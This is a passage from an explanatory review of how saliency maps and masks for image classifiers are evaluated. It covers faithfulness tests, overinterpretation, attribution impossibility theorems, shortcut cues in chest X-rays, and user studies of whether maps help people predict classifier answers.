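Passing this check is weak evidence that a map is faithful, since a map of pure noise would also change when the classifier is randomised. Møller and colleagues ran the check on nine methods, including their own explainer, Ra-NEM, in which a trained hider ranks all the pixels. The rank correlation between Ra-NEM's maps before and after randomisation was 0.051. This doesn't support their conclusion that the hider has learned more than how to outline objects. The hider takes the classifier's internal signals as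 input, not the picture, so randomising the classifier would change its maps even if it had only learned to outline objects.

### What people look at

Many studies compare maps with something people produce, such as an outline of the object or a record of where they looked. A map that agrees is *plausible*, meaning that it looks right to a person. A map can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. The horse classifier relies on the tag, so a map that marks the horse is plausible but wrong. An auditor needs the faithful map, which marks the tag, even though it is implausible.

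In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared eye-tracking records with maps from three kinds of network: convolutional networks, vision transformers and Vision Mamba, a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence. They used chest X-rays and pictures of birds and emotional faces. For each picture, they scaled the map and the gaze record so that each added up to 1, then measured their similarity in three ways. The convolutional networks had more diffuse maps, which correlated well with human gaze in general settings. The transformers' maps highlighted small details.

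Stefani and colleagues treat the gaze record as "ground truth". It accurately records where people looked, but it was produced without any network. A low similarity between a map and the gaze record can mean that the network relies on something else or that the map misrepresents the network, and the score doesn't show which. The comparison between designs has the same problem, because each design came with its own way of making maps. If researchers had already established that the maps were faithful, comparing them with gaze would be a useful way to find out whether the network relies on what people look at.

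Even similarity to gaze depends on how it is measured. The Mamba maps overlapped almost completely with the gaze records but had almost no correlation with them. To show how this can happen, an invented example uses a picture with four regions, with map values of 0.28, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.22 and gaze values of 0.28, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.22. The two share 94% of their weight because both are nearly flat, but their correlation is zero.

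Innani and colleagues first test whether changing the marked region of a microscope slide changes the prediction, then ask separately whether a pathologist finds the region medically sensible. A pathologist would reject a map that marks the edge of the slide, but if changing that edge changes the prediction, the map reveals a serious fault in the classifier.

### Masking methods against gradient methods

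The broadest recent comparison is by Møller and colleagues, who scored nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, using black for deletion and blur for insertion. The last column shows how much the map changes when the picture changes slightly, where lower is better.

| Method | Kind | Insertion minus deletion | Change under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | Trained hider | 0.494 | 0.152 |
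| Information bottleneck | Mask fitted to each picture | 0.455 | 0.189 |
| NEMt | Trained hider | 0.423 | 0.435 |
| RISE | Random masks | 0.422 | 0.362 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Gradient | 0.390 | 0.599 |
| Smooth mask, 10% of the area | Mask fitted to each picture | 0.386 | 0.730 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | 0.374 | 1.298 |
| Grad-SHAP | Gradient | 0.343 | 1.350 |
| Saliency | Gradient | 0.294 | 1.332 |

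Masking methods take the first four places. The smooth mask does worse, but Møller and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to it because it is meant to find one region, not to rank every pixel. The information bottleneck comes second, but its averages leave out the vision transformer, so that rank is uncertain. RISE is accurate but takes about 3,000 times as long as Ra-NEM.

Ra-NEM's first place needs the most caution because its training closely resembles the test. It trains on different pictures, but it maximises the score after keeping the top-ranked pixels, for randomly chosen numbers of pixels and with the same black and blurred fills as the test. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which also trains an explainer to rank pixels, addresses this objection by adding ROAD and a comparison with object outlines, and reports gains on both. ROAD is a useful second test of faithfulness,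 but the comparison with outlines measures plausibility.

Results also differ widely between networks, which the averages don't show. On VGG16, RISE came first and Ra-NEM came fifth, 0.139 behind. RISE did poorly on the vision transformer and on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network. Møller and colleagues suggest that smooth, rounded maps suit the older convolutional networks better than networks that cut the picture into patches. Testing methods on the network to be explained is therefore a better way to choose one than relying on the average.

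Rankings of explanation methods often agree across tests of the same family. Møller and colleagues repeated the comparison on ConvNeXt with three fills, and the order was always Ra-NEM, RISE, integrated gradients, although the scores varied considerably (Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with black and 0.261 with blur). The order was also the same when they measured how much of the picture had to be blackened to change the class. On ResNet-50, this was 17% with Ra-NEM's ranking, 24% with RISE's and 31% with that of integrated gradients. But these are only three methods, with large gaps between them, and all the tests hide pixels. Picard and colleagues tested more methods with more fills and found that the deletion ranking did not hold. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes ranking methods over many settings at once, which makes a result less dependent on any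 single choice but can't remove a bias that all the settings share.

Similar scores on a faithfulness test can also mislead. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. Altering the stop that the gradient method ranked highest changed the network's decision in about half of the steps. The rates for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method, were within 0.02 of that on average, but the three methods disagreed about which kind of information mattered most.

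## What a mask tells its reader

The fourth premise of the goldfinch argument was that the head means the same thing to the network as to the person reading the map. It is hardest to defend when a mask preserves the prediction but shows nothing a person can recognise.

### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for the pixels that image classifiers need. On CIFAR-10, they ran the backward search for sufficient input subsets, kept the last 5% of the pixels, 51 of 1,024, and replaced the rest with the average colour. These are the accuracies of networks trained on whole pictures:

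| Network | Whole pictures | Chosen 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the chosen pixels than about the whole pictures. Four volunteers then tried to name the objects in 100 pictures that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. Four volunteers is a small sample, but their accuracy was far below the roughly 94% that people achieve on whole CIFAR-10 pictures.

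A faster, gradient-based search gave similar results on ImageNet. Inception v3 classified 77.2% of whole photographs correctly, and 73.9% when only a chosen 10% of the pixels remained. In a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mostly on the plate and the table. Carter and colleagues call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that mean nothing to people.

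### Odd cues or an artefact

The masks may expose networks that use statistical patterns people don't notice. Or they may be artefacts, because a thorough search can find specks that fool a network once the rest of the picture is gone. Carter and colleagues favour the first explanation and point out that the visible pixels keep their original colours, unlike those in an adversarial example. But the search has changed the other 95% of the picture, and choosing which pixels to change can be enough to fool a network.

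Carter and colleagues conclude that the chosen pixels carry real patterns, mainly because new networks trained on only those pixels correctly classified 92.5% to 95.0% of test pictures masked in the same way. However, the search favours pixels that support the class the original network predicted from the whole picture, so the choice of pixels can leak that prediction to the new networks.

A result in their appendix suggests that this happened. ResNet20 is right 92.5% of the time on whole pictures, but 94.9% of the time when it is trained and tested on only the 5% of pixels chosen for ResNet18. Removing 95% of a picture shouldn't make it easier to classify. The new accuracy is almost exactly that of ResNet18 on the same pixels, so ResNet20 has probably learned to infer ResNet18's prediction from the mask. Similarly, ResNet18's accuracy drops from 95.2% to 92.5% when it trains on pixels chosen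 for ResNet20.

Choosing pixels at random can't reveal the class, so any accuracy above guessing must come from the pixels themselves. Networks trained on a random 5% of CIFAR-10 pixels still got 50% to 54% right, about five times the rate of guessing. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 64.5% after training on a random 10% of pixels, compared with 71.4% for chosen ones. Scattered pixels therefore contain a lot of information about the class, but these results don't show that a network trained on whole pictures uses such unusual cues.

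Other results point in different directions:

- The chosen pixels rarely work for another network. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, managed only 25.8%. Carter and colleagues infer that each network learns different cues. Specks that exploit the quirks of one network would give the same result.
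- Overconfidence isn't the whole explanation. Adjusting ResNet18 so that its confidence matched its accuracy raised the average size of a 99% sufficient subset only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the picture.
- The location of the pixels depends partly on the search. For ResNet20, they clustered along the bottom edge until the researchers broke ties at random, and then they moved towards the centre. The gradient-based search also favoured edges on CIFAR-10, so its finding that ImageNet classifiers rely on the borders of photographs needs some caution.
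- Sufficient subsets were smaller for pictures that the networks misclassified. Confidence was lower on those pictures, which should have made the subsets larger. This is the best evidence of a connection with mistakes on whole pictures.

A more direct test would be to paste the chosen pixels into ordinary pictures of other classes and check whether the network still makes its original prediction, much as Wu and colleagues did with the pixels chosen by Anchors. Until someone does this, the masks show only how few pixels are enough for the prediction when the rest of the picture is blank. The network may rely on different pixels when given the whole picture.

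### Where, but not what

A mask can be easy to read and still not show which feature of the marked region the network uses. If it marks the goldfinch's wing, the network may be using the yellow, the black-and-white bars, the texture of the feathers or the outline, and the mask is the same in each case. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an animal's ear. Knowing that a network uses the ear doesn't reveal whether it responds to a pointed ear or a round one.

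An experimenter can find which property of a region affects the score by changing one property at a time. Hiding the goldfinch's wing lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.70. If turning the wing grey, with its pattern and outline intact, lowers the score to 0.72, colour accounts for most of the wing's effect. Masking a named concept, as Tokas and colleagues do, doesn't replace this test, because the mask also hides the region's other properties.

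Some properties, such as a sepia tone, are spread across the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a public collection of chest X-rays, COVIDx, in which sharpness and contrast differ between patients with and without COVID-19. A network could use this difference to make its diagnosis, but no small mask could isolate it.

### What an attribution can't reveal about small changes

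Users also read attributions as predictions about change. They may want to know whether a slightly higher credit score would help a loan applicant, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that many attribution methods can't reliably answer such questions. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

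- *Completeness*, the efficiency axiom of Shapley values, means that the attributions add up to the score minus the average score over a *baseline*, such as a black picture or the training data.
- *Linearity* means that if a model adds up separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also needs two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user asks about. Second, the possible models must include ones that show the behaviour in question within this range and are simple and piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second condition.

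Suppose a user wants to tell whether the score rises or falls as the feature increases, and has some rule for deciding this from the attribution. Let the *sensitivity* be the rule's lowest probability of answering "falls" for any model that falls, and the *specificity* its lowest probability of answering "rises" for any model that rises. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin without looking at the attribution reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing. The same is true for any other pair of behaviours, such as "changes" and "stays the same".

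The proof shows that for every behaviour near the input and every attribution, some model has both. An invented example with one feature shows how. The feature's present value is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about values from 0.8 to 1.2. The score follows straight lines between the points in the table:

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 1 | Score at 1.2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
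| Rising | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Falling | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Flat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With one feature, completeness means the attribution must equal the score at 1 minus the score at 0. The attribution is therefore 0.5 in all three models, although increasing the feature helps in one, hurts in another and has no effect in the third.

The theorem means that, without further assumptions about the model, a positive attribution doesn't imply that more of a feature would raise the score, and a zero doesn't imply that the feature makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero made no difference. The Shapley value of 0.5 is still correct as a difference from the baseline. The theorem is a worst-case result, and a particular trained network may behave more simply. It also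 doesn't cover a switch between visible and hidden, because a switch has no range of nearby values. Shapley values are ambiguous there for a different reason, as with the OR and AND classifiers.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tables and three picture collections, then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables, but no method did well on pictures. The picture tests used single pixels as features, so they provide little evidence about larger regions.

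The alternative is to run the model on the changes in question. Suppose the score can't change by more than *L* times the change in the feature. If some change of up to *δ* in the feature alters the score by at least *ε*, then *n* runs at random values detect this with probability

1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))^*n*

and the test never raises a false alarm. With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, five runs give a probability of 0.92. For ten pixels that may matter only in combination, the same reliability takes about 20,000 runs, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. A user with a definite suspicion can avoid most of this work. To find out whether a copyright tag makes a network answer "horse", one can paste the tag onto 100 cars and count the horses.

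### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested such suspicions on networks they trained to detect COVID-19, using the same approach as several published systems. In one data set, the 408 positive X-rays came from publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere.

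The maps came from a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. They sometimes marked the lungs, but they often also marked the shoulders, the edges of the picture and the letters that identify the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues then edited the X-rays to check whether these places mattered. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative picture lowered the positive picture's log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 and raised the negative picture's by 13.85. If these are natural logarithms, the odds fell by a factor of about 280 and rose by a factor of about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive picture's odds as much, and only about four raised the negative picture's odds more.

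Moving the shoulders of a negative picture to its top corners, where they usually appear in positive ones, raised the log odds by 6.57. The printed figures describe individual pictures, so they don't show the average size of the effects, but they do confirm that the networks respond to features unrelated to the disease. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, such shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs.

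The maps were useful here because people who knew X-rays looked at them and tested what they saw. These researchers also had a good idea of what to look for, because an earlier study had found that networks can detect pneumonia from differences in the text on X-rays.

### A false cue that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens without such a suspicion. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis or identify dog breeds. In the training pictures of one class, they added a cue, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures made the network assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if none of the cues did so for more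 than 10%.

They tested four gradient-based methods, none of which hides parts of the input, and measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marks only the cue. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and two random pictures score well below 0.1. On the hand X-rays, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for a tag that the network relied on, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for a blurred background. When a normal network was given pictures with the tag, its maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61, although it did not rely on the tag. *Feature salience* (2026) likewise concludes from experiments with watermarks and lightness that explanations reflect how conspicuous a feature is, not how informative it is for the task.

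A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without it. On such pictures, three of the four methods produced rather different maps for the two kinds of network, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But the difference doesn't identify the tag, and a user with one network has no second map to compare. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect an unknown cue when researchers compare networks with and without it. This comparison helps evaluate methods, but an auditor rarely has a copy of the network without the cue.

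Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one randomly chosen group about possible false cues and left the other group uninformed. The participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Network with false cue, not told | Network with false cue, told |
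|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who saw TCAV's scores for named concepts and knew about possible cues clearly rejected the faulty network. The SmoothGrad maps lowered its rating by a point compared with no explanation, but a median of 3 would hardly keep a faulty network out of use.

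### Whether maps help people predict a classifier

Asking people whether they like or trust an explanation doesn't show whether they have understood the classifier. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, asked 65 graduate students to rate whether each map gave enough information and made them trust the classification, but a misleading map could get high ratings on both.

Colin and colleagues instead tested whether people could predict the classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks, and about 240 per task passed the screening, roughly 30 for each kind of explanation. Each person studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a map. They then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps, and repeated this twice with new examples. One group saw maps made without the classifier, to check whether any coloured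 map would help by making people look harder. The table averages the three rounds:

| Map shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Made without the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Sliding square | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

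The husky classifier relied on the background, snow or grass, and maps helped people discover this. The kind of explanation accounted for 8.9% of the variation in people's scores on the husky task and 4.2% on the leaf task. The sliding square gave a statistically significant gain over no map for the huskies but not for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes, where half of the classifier's answers were wrong.

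Deletion scores didn't predict which maps would help. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when the marked regions of the two classes look alike, because people then need to know what the classifier detects in those regions as well as where they are. Their measurements of visual similarity fit this explanation, but there were only three tasks, so other differences between them could be responsible. The fox task also raises the question of why the classifier chose one species over another, which a map for a single class may not answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is still no agreement on which of these questions a map should address.

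*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied the correctness of its heat maps. Participants used the maps to learn to predict how a simulated AI would sort signals into two classes. The maps overlapped the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The researchers knew the true evidence because they had built it into the signals. Even completely correct maps did not ensure accurate predictions.

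People may also approve of the wrong evidence. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants judged AI systems by which features of a scene the systems represented. They didn't penalise a system for using irrelevant background as well as the relevant features, and they gave higher ratings to a system that used the background instead of the relevant features. They may have been applying habits from explanations between people, who often keep the background the same to make a difference stand out.

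The medical evidence is no more encouraging. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. Sarpong and Commey point out that tests with experts using deployed systems are often the most relevant to decisions but are still rare.

### Reading a single mask

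Suppose a mask leaves only the goldfinch's head visible and fills the rest with grey, and the network still gives a score of 0.88. The reader can infer that the head is enough for this network to reach 0.88 on this picture with this filling. Trying other fillings would show whether the grey affects the score, and editing the head would show which of its properties matter.

The reader cannot conclude that the network ignores the wing, because one input can have several sufficient sets. *AtomEx* (2026) shows these alternatives with a scorecard instead of a mask. In its scorecard for beagles, one group of image parts is worth 5 points, four other groups are worth 2 each, and the answer is "yes" if the total is at least 6. The 5-point group plus any other group is enough, and so are any three of the 2-point groups. A mask that showed one of these combinations would be correct but would not show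 the rule. *AtomEx* also describes a study in which people learn a scorecard from six solved examples and then predict the classifier's answers for new photographs.

A single mask also can't show how common a pattern is, so *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks regions over a whole data set, compares the rankings between models and tests the differences statistically. A mask doesn't describe the task in general either. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained several kinds of network to predict people's judgements of how authentic a picture is. The cues that people use could not be identified from the networks' good predictions, and one family of networks mostly tracked image quality.

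Finally, a sensible-looking mask doesn't mean that the prediction is right. The 2026 study of chest X-rays at a new hospital found that the maps changed between hospitals but didn't show where the classifier was wrong. For its convolutional network, the relation between a plausible map and a correct answer reversed from one hospital to the other. A mask on the copyright tag is a good reason to test the classifier by pasting the tag onto pictures of cars, and a mask on the horse doesn't make that test unnecessary.
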